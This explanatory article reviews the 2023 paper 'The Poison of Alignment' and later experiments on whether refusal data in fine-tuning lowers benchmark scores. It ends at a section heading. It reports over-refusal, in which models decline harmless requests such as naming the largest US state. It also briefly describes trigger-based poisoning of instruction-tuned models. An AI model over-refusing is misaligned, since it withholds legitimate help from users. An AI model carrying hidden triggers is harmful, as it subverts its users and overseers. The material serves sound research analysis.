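# "The Poison of Alignment": does refusal data in instruction tuning lower reasoning scores?

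## What did the paper claim, and what is needed to understand it?

*The Poison of Alignment*, a machine-learning paper from August 2023, reported that a small open language model scored between 4% and 33% worse on reasoning tests when its fine-tuning data included refusals than when they were removed. Aibek Bekbayev, Sungbae Chun, Yerzat Dulat and James Yamazaki, most of them at the company GOAT AI, concluded that refusals act like poison in a training set.

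The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released the month before. Readers have since taken the result as evidence of an *alignment tax*, a loss of capability caused by training a model to be safe or to follow human wishes. Whether it is good evidence depends on exactly what the four authors removed and what their tests measure.

### Fine-tuning on examples

A language model starts out as a *base model*, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often continue that way. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they pair prompts with the answers they want and train the model further to imitate those answers. When the prompts are instructions, people also call this instruction tuning.

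Suppose a training prompt asks why bread dough needs to rest, and the answer explains that resting lets the gluten relax. The model assigns a probability to each token in the answer, and the loss is the sum of −log p(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens) over those tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this sum, which makes the answer more probable.

Suppose another prompt asks for help forging a prescription, and the answer apologises and declines. This is a *refusal*, an answer that turns down a request or says the model cannot or should not help. The loss uses the same formula for this example and doesn't mark it as being about safety, so a model could learn a narrow habit from it, such as declining to help with forgery, or a much broader one, such as opening with an apology whenever a request looks awkward.

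Some developers write refusals into their training data on purpose. For *LIMA*, a study of how little fine-tuning data a model needs, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote full or partial refusals for 13 of their 1,000 training prompts. Other developers pick up refusals by copying another model's answers. In 2023, they could cheaply get tens of thousands of decent answers by collecting them from ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 ChatGPT dialogues that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and kept roughly 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English conversations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse questionable requests, so copying its conversations wholesale also copies its refusals. The more of this data Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on, the less toxic text the models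 produced, because they had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues counted that as a benefit. Bekbayev and colleagues found the same kind of material in OpenAssistant and Guanaco, two open instruction datasets, but considered it harmful.

### What the authors meant by "aligned"

Bekbayev and colleagues use *aligned answer* to mean a refusal or similar evasive reply in training data. This is much narrower than ordinary usage, so the paper's title is much broader than its experiment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and its account of helpfulness begins with a clear attempt to do the task. By that definition, the answer about bread dough is as aligned as the refusal to forge a prescription, and a dataset with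 every refusal deleted still consists mostly of alignment data.

A second gap is that Bekbayev and colleagues used only SFT, whereas people who talked about aligning a chatbot in 2023 usually meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version of RLHF. The researchers began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Human labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Because Bekbayev and colleagues did only the first of these steps, their result bears on refusals in SFT data and only indirectly, if at all, on whether training with human feedback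 lowers reasoning scores.

### The alignment tax before 2023

The early measurements of the alignment tax were made on models that are now many generations old. They are still worth knowing because they already fitted badly with the simple view that alignment makes models worse at reasoning.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues described the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Their main test used a very small intervention, a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They put the prompt before each task and compared scores with and without it, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did clearly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the loss did not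 depend strongly on model size.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF itself lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including DROP, which Bekbayev and colleagues later used too. When the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning, most of the loss went away and labelers liked the outputs just as much, so at least part of the loss came from how the RLHF was done.

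In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then trained models of many sizes on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, which included politely refusing harmful requests. Small models performed much worse than their base versions after this training, a loss the authors called "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base versions when the test prompt contained no worked examples, and matched them when it did. The authors called this an alignment bonus, and added in a footnote that extrapolating from small models alone to large ones could lead to wrong conclusions.

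The warning in that footnote is fair, but it's hard to say how strongly it applies to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, while Askell and colleagues trained Anthropic's early models on 400 billion, so models of the same size from the two families aren't directly comparable.

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) still applies the term to any case where better preference scores come with worse results on other language tasks. Since 2025, researchers have also used *safety tax* for the loss of reasoning ability when a reasoning model gets safety training.

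### The four tests

Bekbayev and colleagues measured reasoning with four benchmarks from *INSTRUCTEVAL*, a public test suite for fine-tuned models that Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) had released two months earlier. None of these benchmarks tests safety, so a refusal never counts as a correct answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | How it is scored | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law and medicine | Share correct, with four options per question | 14,079 in the test set |
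| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of puzzle and language problem | Multiple choice, or exact match with the reference answer | About 6,500 |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a short description | Share of functions that pass all their unit tests | 164 |
| DROP | Read a paragraph, then count, sort or add to answer a question | F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference | About 96,000 in the full dataset |

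Of the benchmarks, MMLU is the least obviously a test of reasoning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), using questions that students collected from practice exams and similar sources. Chia and colleagues classify it as a test of world knowledge. A model that guesses gets about 25%, so scores in the twenties are close to meaningless.

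BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a set of 23 tasks selected from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200. The selection excluded tasks that had no human scores to compare with, tasks on which the best model already beat the average human rater, and several other groups (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) counts 27 tasks because it treats subtasks separately. The tasks include evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out the order of objects from clues, and spotting sarcasm. *The Poison of Alignment* lists 204 tasks for BBH, which is the figure for the larger BIG-bench. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the test suite uses the 23-task version.

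HumanEval has only 164 coding problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because models train on GitHub, which already holds solutions to most published exercises. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Each problem changes the score by 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points can reflect only a handful of problems.

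A typical DROP question might ask how many more yards one player gained than another, which means finding both numbers in the passage and subtracting. When DROP came out, human experts scored 96.4% and the best existing systems scored 32.7% (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

### The dispute over imitation

"The Poison of Alignment" came out during a debate over whether cheap fine-tuning made open models more capable. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that training on ChatGPT's outputs teaches a model ChatGPT's style but very little of its ability, and that ability comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on those outputs, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on broad chat data brought no improvement over the base model on any benchmark they tried, including MMLU and HumanEval,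 and sometimes lowered the score. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before fine-tuning and 10 after training on the chat mixture. Training the same model on 6,000 synthetic questions like those in the test raised its score to 22.

Gudibande and colleagues suspected that scores fell because the training data was chatty and the benchmark questions were terse. Their toxicity results had shown that the data also taught models to refuse, but they did not connect this with the lower scores. Bekbayev and colleagues proposed that connection.

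LIMA, published the same month, took a similar view of pretraining but was much more optimistic about fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. In smaller experiments, filtering the training answers for quality raised helpfulness ratings by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more data of the same kind did little. People concluded from LIMA that data quality matters more than quantity. But Zhou and colleagues measured quality by how much judges liked the answers, and did not show that a cleaner dataset makes a model reason better. *Revisiting the Superficial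 Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) later reported that training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics, gave much better results on that task than training on 1,000 LIMA-style examples.

The figures that Chia and colleagues published in June 2023 are consistent with this. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, scored 3.5 points higher than its base model on MMLU and 1.8 higher on HumanEval, the same on BBH, and 2.4 lower on DROP. Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a huge collection of explicit language tasks, gained 29.3 points on MMLU and 49.7 on DROP over a much weaker base model. Fine-tuning could therefore change these scores a great deal, but chat data mostly didn't.

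To explain this, Bekbayev and colleagues argued that chat data does improve reasoning, but that the refusals mixed into it lower scores and hide the gain. If they are right, removing the refusals should reveal an improvement over the base model. That prediction can be tested, which is a strength of the paper. They took the emphasis on data quality from LIMA and added a specific claim about which data is bad.

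### Why "poison"?

The word "poison" comes from computer security, where data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into someone else's training set. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) showed that as few as 100 planted examples could make a model misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appeared. With "James Bond" as the phrase and enough planted examples, the models classified nearly all negative texts that mentioned him as positive, on thirteen tasks that had no planted examples. The parallel with refusals is that a few examples can have effects far beyond their own subject.

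The comparison doesn't go much further than that. Wan and colleagues describe an adversary who uses a hidden trigger, and they stress that the attack is hard to notice because accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. Bekbayev and colleagues describe refusals that have no trigger and that nobody planted as an attack, and they report a drop in scores on ordinary test questions.

A closer precedent is *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Shu and colleagues, because the poison in that study consisted of refusals. The researchers took a dataset of 52,000 instructions and asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it could not answer some of the harmless ones. They then replaced the original answers with these refusals in up to 10% of the data. Models trained on this data learned to refuse harmless requests, a behavior called *over-refusal*. One declined to name the largest US state on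 the grounds that it had no access to real-time information.

Shu and colleagues also checked MMLU, but their model of 1.3 billion parameters scored too close to chance for the comparison to detect the kind of damage that Bekbayev and colleagues reported on a stronger model two months later. With 10% refusals in the training data, it scored 25.4%, within a tenth of a point of the clean model, and guessing gives 25%. The unchanged score therefore doesn't contradict the later paper.

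## How was the claim tested, and do refusals explain the lower scores?

The experiment compares two copies of Llama 2, one fine-tuned on data with refusals and one on data without them. Whether the refusals explain the difference in scores depends on what else was removed from the dataset along with them.

### Building the dataset

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) collected conversations for *The Poison of Alignment* from GoatChat, GOAT AI's chatbot app, which had over 3 million users. They first removed chats in which user and assistant messages did not alternate. This happened when a bug let a user send two messages in a row, or when a message never reached the model, possibly because it contained racist or sexist language. They also removed chats in mixed languages, very short inputs, sessions with few tokens per message, and sessions where the user kept repeating a query.

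They called the result GoatAssistant and merged it with Guanaco to make the data more varied. Then they removed exact and near-duplicate chats, which cut the dataset by 17.4%.

The last step was to remove the aligned answers, which cut the data by about a third. Bekbayev and colleagues justified this by arguing that most such answers give the user very little information, and that the prompts behind them are often not inappropriate.

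A third is a lot compared with LIMA, where Zhou and colleagues wrote refusals for about 1% of the prompts. Bekbayev and colleagues don't explain how they identified aligned answers. If they searched for a phrase such as "as an AI language model", for example, they would also have deleted any answers that open with the phrase and then help.

"The Poison of Alignment" also doesn't specify whether single answers or whole conversations were deleted. If whole conversations were deleted, long ones would have been much more likely to be removed. Suppose 5% of answers are refusals, scattered at random. A conversation with two answers then has about a 10% chance of containing a refusal, and one with ten answers has about a 40% chance. The cleaned dataset would have shorter conversations as well as fewer refusals, and either could cause a difference in scores.

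### Training and results

Bekbayev and colleagues trained each model for one *epoch*, a single pass through its data. They used a batch size of 512 (the number of examples behind each update of the weights) and a learning rate of 1e-4 (which sets the size of the updates). They had originally trained for three epochs, but found that going beyond one made the model worse. They report a single result for each dataset.

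| Test | Base Llama 2 | Fine-tuned, "with alignment" | Fine-tuned, "no alignment" | Gain from removal, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 | 3.7 | 8.1% |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 | 1.4 | 4.1% |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 | 3.1 | 33.3% |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 | 5.5 | 24.3% |

The headline figure of 4–33% comes from the last column, which shows the gain from removing refusals as a share of the lower score. In the abstract, this becomes the "aligned" model scoring 4–33% *worse*, but a loss should be a share of the higher score, which would make it 4–25%. In percentage points, the gains range from 1.4 to 5.5. HumanEval has the largest percentage gain only because both models scored so low on it.

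If refusals hide the benefit of chat data, the model trained without them should beat its base model. It does on MMLU and BBH, by 3.4 and 3.7 points, but it scores 1.8 points below the base model on HumanEval and 3.5 points below it on DROP. Something other than refusals must have lowered those two scores, since the refusals had been removed from the training data. On DROP, one possible cause is the chattiness that Gudibande and colleagues suspected, because a correct number inside a long sentence loses marks.

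The BBH scores also fit the theory poorly, because most of the improvement came while the refusals were still in the data. The model trained on the aligned dataset beat the base model by 2.2 points, and removing the refusals then added another 1.4. Yet Bekbayev and colleagues remark that this model "did not improve over the base model", and they take this as confirming Gudibande and colleagues.

### How much of this could be luck?

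A test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. The standard error measures the typical size of this effect. For two models that get shares p₁ and p₂ of n questions right, the standard error of the gap between them is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

and a gap smaller than about two standard errors is hard to tell from luck.

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 33% gain amounts to 20 problems solved against 15. The gap is 3.1 points and its standard error is 3.4 points, so the gap is about 0.9 standard errors. This calculation assumes the two models were tested on separate sets of problems. They were tested on the same problems, which can make a comparison more precise. But even if the better model solved all 15 of the other's problems and five more, which is the best case for the paper's claim, an exact sign test would give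 a p-value of 0.06, which isn't conclusive.

The item counts for the other tests come from Chia and colleagues, whose test suite Bekbayev and colleagues used. BBH has 6,511 items, and its gap is about 1.7 standard errors. DROP has only 588, a tiny part of the full dataset, and its gap is about 2.2 standard errors. The DROP estimate treats each answer as right or wrong, which slightly overstates the uncertainty because the real scoring gives partial credit. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and the model trained without refusals got about 500 more of them right, a gap of about 6 standard errors, which is far too large to explain by the choice of questions.

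Scores also depend on how people run the test. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a study of why fine-tuning can lower benchmark scores, reports 12.20 on HumanEval for the same base Llama 2 that Bekbayev and colleagues scored at 14.02. The difference is three problems, the same as the gap between the base model and the refusal-free model in the table above.

This arithmetic leaves out variation between training runs. Training the same model twice on the same data, with the examples in a different order, gives two models with somewhat different scores. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, trained each of their models three times and reported the spread. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, their figures imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 points for the steadiest model and about 4 for the least steady. These are rough estimates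 from three runs each, on different models. A gap of 3.7 points between two single runs would be convincing if the standard deviation were 0.2, but could easily arise by chance if it were 4. Bekbayev and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell where their models fall in that range.

### The released model

GOAT AI put one model from this project online, where other people could test it. It is almost certainly the paper's refusal-free model. The model card, *GOAT-7B-Community model*, links to the paper and gives scores of 49.31 on MMLU and 35.7 on BBH, which match the "no alignment" column. It lists the training data as 72,000 dialogues from GoatChat and OpenAssistant, the collection Guanaco comes from. GOAT AI posted the model on 24 July, a month before the paper, according to the upload history in *GOAT-7B-Community* (2023).

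The model card also gives results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI platform Hugging Face. For the base model, Hugging Face's *Llama 2 (7B)* lists the score ranges a correct test run should produce with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* includes a leaderboard entry for a compressed copy of the base model, though compression can itself lower scores.

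| Test | GOAT-7B-Community | Base Llama 2 7B, expected range | Base Llama 2 7B, compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.58 | 45–47 | 43.99 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 48.81 | 51–54 | 52.05 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 74.63 | 76–78 | 77.59 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 72.30 | 74–76 | 72.93 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.47 | 12–15 | 5.00 |

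A separate evaluation supports the MMLU score reported in "The Poison of Alignment", coming within 0.3 points of it. The rest of the table suggests that the improvement was narrow, because the refusal-free model scored below the expected range for its base model on the other four tests.

GSM8K shows by far the biggest shortfall and is also the least reliable figure. Fu and colleagues measured 13.57 for the base model, well inside the expected range, but the compressed copy scored only 5.00 on the leaderboard. Either compression removed most of the model's arithmetic ability or the leaderboard's setup lowered the score. If the setup was responsible, GOAT's score of 4.47 may be too low for the same reason.

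The leaderboard also gives GOAT-7B-Community 6.91 on DROP, against 28.10 in the paper, but the leaderboard score is best ignored because the scoring was faulty. Hugging Face explained in *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post on the DROP results, that the scoring code failed to recognize a correct number if a line break followed it. The software also ended each answer at the first full stop, which cut every decimal answer short. Most models scored below 10, and Hugging Face removed the test from the leaderboard.

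These results support only the score of 49.31 for the model trained without refusals, while the 45.63 for the model trained with refusals comes from the paper's own measurement.

### Did the refusals cause the gap?

Even if the MMLU gap showed up again in a second pair of runs, it could have causes other than refusals, because deleting a third of a dataset changes several things at once.

The simplest of these is the amount of training. Each model trained for one epoch, so the one with the larger dataset took about 50% more updates. If the 72,000 dialogues on the model card are what remained after cleaning, the refusal-free model took about 140 updates and the "aligned" model about 210. Bekbayev and colleagues had seen quality fall with longer training. Their observation isn't a perfect match, since a second epoch repeats old examples, whereas the extra 70 updates used new ones. Still, it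 gave them a reason to train both models for the same number of updates, which they did not do.

Fu and colleagues studied this problem directly on the same base model, Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on growing amounts of Tülu 2, a mixture of 326,154 examples from 11 open datasets, and tracked its MMLU and BBH scores. Both scores rose at first and then declined as the data grew. The decline persisted when they kept only examples that an automatic quality rater had scored above a threshold, and also when they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text to preserve what the model had already learned.

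To find out what the model was learning late in training, Fu and colleagues split the data into ten parts, trained on nine in turn, and held the last one back. After each part, they divided the drop in loss on the training data by the drop on the held-back data. This ratio began near 1, meaning that what the model learned also helped on unseen examples, and rose to nearly 20 by the end. They concluded that the model was by then mostly learning quirks of the dataset, and suggested that this damages its knowledge. If so, a model trained on 50% more data could score lower regardless of what the extra data contained.

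Fu and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones, with a batch size of 16 and three epochs. Their point of decline therefore can't be carried over to a run of 140 or 210 large updates. Even after the late decline, the model was well ahead of where it started, scoring 49.74 on MMLU after ordinary fine-tuning on the full mixture, against 45.96 for the base.

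That last result is itself a problem for the poison theory. Fu and colleagues took no step aimed at refusals, and about a third of the examples in their mixture came from ShareGPT, yet they got a slightly larger MMLU gain than Bekbayev and colleagues. The mixture also included many exam-like tasks, which probably explains much of the gain, but the result still shows that refusals need not cancel the benefit of fine-tuning.

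When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on other datasets, MMLU ranged from 44.72 with Camel, a collection of synthetic science and mathematics problems, to 47.19 with Evol-Instruct, a general instruction set. Including the 49.74 from Tülu 2, scores varied by 5 points depending on the data. The 3.7-point gap is smaller than that, so a change in topics, length or style that came with the deletion could have been enough to produce it.

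The usual way to test whether removing refusals caused the higher score is a *random-removal control*, a third model trained after deleting the same amount of data at random. If it had scored about 49 on MMLU, like the model trained without refusals, the refusals would have been irrelevant. If it had stayed near 45.6, like the model trained with them, the paper's explanation would have been much stronger. Bekbayev and colleagues did not train this control, and nobody else can train it on their data because GOAT AI will not release the dataset, according to the model card.

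Reddy and colleagues did include such a control in an October 2026 study about finding training examples that make models less safe. They randomly deleted 20% of Tülu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, had higher scores on all six capability measures when trained on the remaining data than when trained on the full dataset. Its instruction-following score rose from 37.2 to 45.2, competition mathematics from 26.3 to 31.2, and medical exam questions from 24.1 to 28.1.

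These six gains probably don't show that deleting arbitrary data helps. None reaches two standard errors, and the very wide error margins on the full-data model suggest that at least one of its three runs went badly. With the other three models, random deletion raised the score in 10 of 18 comparisons, about what chance would give. Reddy and colleagues also list a single number of training steps, so the models with less data probably took just as many updates, and the study may not test the effect of shorter training.

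The Qwen result illustrates how little it means for several test scores to move together. All four of Bekbayev and colleagues' scores rose when they removed refusals, but those scores come from the same two models, and one unlucky training run can lower all four.

The paper's explanation is still reasonable. If a third of the training conversations contain an evasive reply, the model is trained heavily on evasion and could start evading harmless questions too, as happened in the experiments by Shu and colleagues. A large gap on MMLU is roughly what one would expect if the same thing happened here.

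Even then, the gap could have two explanations. The "aligned" model might have reasoned as well as the other one but declined or dodged some of the questions, which would be over-refusal. Or it might have tried to answer and got more of them wrong, which is what people usually mean by damaged reasoning. Bekbayev and colleagues could have separated these by counting the refusals among the test answers, but they report no such count. They also ran no safety tests, so we don't know how often either model refused harmful requests, or whether the refusals in the training data had taught the "aligned" model to refuse anything.

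## What happened when others removed or added refusal data?

Nobody outside GOAT AI can rerun the experiment exactly, but several groups have removed refusals from other training mixtures or added them, usually as part of a project about something else. The most similar experiment found almost no effect on MMLU, the test on which Bekbayev and colleagues reported their most convincing difference in scores.

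### Removing refusals from Tülu 2

Jiang and colleagues (2024) came closest to replicating the 2023 paper in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 2 7B, on Tülu 2, the general mixture that Fu and colleagues also used, once with its refusals and once without. Tülu 2 includes ShareGPT and OpenAssistant conversations, so at least some of its refusals come from the same kind of source as those in the 2023 paper.

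They had noticed that some harmful requests in Tülu 2 came with contradictory answers, which opened with a refusal and then complied, and they thought a model could not learn to refuse coherently from those. They therefore deleted every example containing a phrase such as "I apologize, but" and planned to add better refusals afterwards. They were not trying to improve the model's capabilities.

The filter left about 300,000 examples. Based on Fu and colleagues' count of the full mixture, it removed roughly 8%, though this is a loose estimate because of rounding.

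Without the refusals, MMLU went from 49.8 to 49.5, GSM8K from 34.0 to 35.0, and HumanEval from 35.6 to 36.4. Jiang and colleagues gave the model ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, so these HumanEval scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones. The GSM8K gain is probably only two questions, because every GSM8K score in the study is a multiple of 0.5, as one would expect from a 200-question test.

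BBH rose from 42.4 to 45.0, the best evidence for the poison theory in any of these later experiments. The gain is larger than the 1.4 points in the 2023 paper, and it is about three standard errors if the model answered all 6,511 items. But Jiang and colleagues also trained 16 models on the refusal-free data plus various kinds and amounts of safety data. Those models scored between 40.8 and 45.9 on BBH, and two beat the refusal-free model. Because scores varied that much between mixtures, with only one run for each, the 2.6-point gap is hard to attribute to refusals.

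Removing the refusals from Tülu 2 changed the model's safety far more than its capability. The model complied with 20.8% of the harmful requests in the standard part of HarmBench before the removal and 59.1% after. Although the refusals were flawed, they had taught the model to turn down most of these requests.

The refusal data had not taught Tülu 2 to refuse much else. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to exterminate pests at home. The model refused 9.6% of them before the filtering and 8.4% after, a difference of three prompts. If refusals lower test scores by making a model evasive in general, the filtering had little evasiveness to remove, which limits what we can conclude about the 2023 paper from this experiment.

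The training also differed. Jiang and colleagues trained for two epochs in batches of 32, or nearly 20,000 small updates, while GOAT AI made perhaps 140 to 210 large ones. The exam-like tasks in Tülu 2 may also keep a model answering multiple-choice questions normally, regardless of its chat data.

### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) ran a similar comparison on a stronger base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The full training mixture had 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (about 12%) were safety prompts. Training without the safety prompts lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. BBH rose from 67.9 to 68.3, while MMLU fell from 62.1 to 62.0, HumanEval from 86.2 to 84.5, and DROP from 61.3 to 59.4.

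| | GoatAssistant and Guanaco (2023) | Tülu 2 (2024) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was removed | "Aligned" answers | Examples with refusal phrases | All safety data |
| Share of the data | About a third | Roughly 8% | 12% |
| Change in MMLU, in points | +3.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Change in BBH | +1.4 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Change in HumanEval | +3.1 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Change in DROP | +5.5 | Not tested | −1.9 |

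Scores on HumanEval and DROP, the tests with the largest relative gains in 2023, both fell here. The HumanEval loss is only about three problems, which is too few to show that safety data improves coding, but the result doesn't support the idea that removing such data helps.

This experiment replicates "The Poison of Alignment" less closely than the Tülu 2 experiment does. Some of the safety prompts are harmless requests with proper answers, so Lambert and colleagues removed good answers along with refusals. They also left in any refusals in the rest of the mixture, which includes real ChatGPT conversations.

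They did, however, measure how much scores vary between training runs with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the test-suite average ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. Removing the safety data lowered the average, excluding the safety column, by about 0.6 points. This is more than the spread between seeds, so the safety data may even have helped a little.

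The 70-billion-parameter model varied much more, with averages from 70.0 to 72.6 depending on the seed. Scores on individual tests usually vary more than their average. The four scores in the 2023 paper rose by an average of 3.4 points, based on one pair of runs. These figures suggest that chance could explain much of such a rise in a model whose scores vary widely between seeds, but almost none of it in a model whose scores are stable.

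### Adding refusals

If refusals lower reasoning scores, adding many of them should have a visible effect. Jiang and colleagues added 200,000 safety examples to their refusal-free version of Tülu 2. Half paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other half paired harmless requests, many worded to look harmful, with ordinary answers. The added refusals made up about a fifth of the resulting 500,000 examples.

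Adding the safety data barely changed the MMLU score, from 49.5 to 49.7, and reduced compliance on HarmBench to 3.1%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that safety data on this scale does not reduce general capabilities. The evidence for this is strong on MMLU, where all 16 of their models with added safety data scored between 48.9 and 49.9.

Their other scores fell, BBH from 45.0 to 42.4 and GSM8K from 35.0 to 33.0. All 16 models scored below 35.0 on GSM8K, and all but two scored below 45.0 on BBH. The average loss across the 16 was about three points on GSM8K and one to two points on BBH. If the safety data caused these losses, one would expect them to grow steadily with the amount of data, but they didn't. All 16 comparisons also share a single baseline, so one lucky run of the refusal-free model would make every other model look worse. Still, these results are compatible with safety data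 slightly lowering reasoning scores.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a newer test. To choose a training mixture for a reasoning model, the developers compared training on 100,000 reasoning examples alone with training on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category. With safety data added, MMLU rose from 52.4 to 53.8 and BBH from 48.7 to 49.7, while competition mathematics fell from 74.6 to 74.2 and HumanEval from 35.4 to 31.7.

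Adding safety data lowered the HumanEval score less than adding any of the other three categories did. The score fell to 30.5 with multilingual data, 28.7 with general chat, and 25.0 with instruction-following examples. A more likely cause than refusals is that almost any material without code dilutes the coding practice. The 2023 paper lacked this kind of comparison, although the developers did not add a matching amount of extra reasoning data as a control.

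Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) published the earliest of these experiments, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, weeks after "The Poison of Alignment" appeared. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Each example paired a harmful request, taken from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke a chatbot, with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5. Most of the replies were refusals.

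| Safety examples added to LLaMA 7B's data | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | OpenBookQA (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | AlpacaEval (answers preferred to a reference model's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

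The scores in these columns show no sign of poisoning, even when safety examples make up 9% of the data, and the results for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B were similar. But the experiment is a weak test of the 2023 claim. It includes none of the four benchmarks that Bekbayev and colleagues used. Also, the first three tests in the table are usually scored by which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. A model can't refuse on such a test, so a habit of refusing would barely affect its score.

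### Over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues did find that adding safety data led to over-refusal. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They found that 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much safer. They suspected that the model over-refused partly because the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

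Newer models also refuse harmless prompts after training on refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe with 1,000 refusals on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and each model refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Qwen2.5 7B refused 66% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They trained no model without refusals, so their capability scores can't show whether the refusals also made the models less capable.

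Lu and colleagues proposed an explanation for how refusals spread. When a model trains on a prompt x with the answer y, the probability of y also changes for any other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to K(x′, x). K measures how strongly training on the two prompts pushes the model's weights in the same direction. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and stayed high throughout training. Teaching the model to refuse one kind therefore raises the chance that it refuses the other.

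Jiang and colleagues have the most useful evidence on whether refusal of harmless requests spreads to exam questions, which is the issue for the 2023 paper. When they added only the harmful requests, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written to look like attempts to trick it. When they also included the harmless requests, it refused 1.6%. Yet MMLU was 49.3 for the first model and 49.7 for the second. A model can thus refuse many harmless requests of one type and still answer exam questions about as well, presumably because a question about contract law looks nothing like a trick prompt.

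There is some evidence that refusals can spread more widely, to ordinary questions. Lu and colleagues tracked the chance that the smaller Qwen model would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms. It reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of a training run of around 490 updates. If GOAT AI's model behaved similarly, its 210-update run might have ended while the model was still liable to refuse ordinary questions, but that is speculation, since the models, batch sizes and data all differ.

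### Why might the 2023 result be different?

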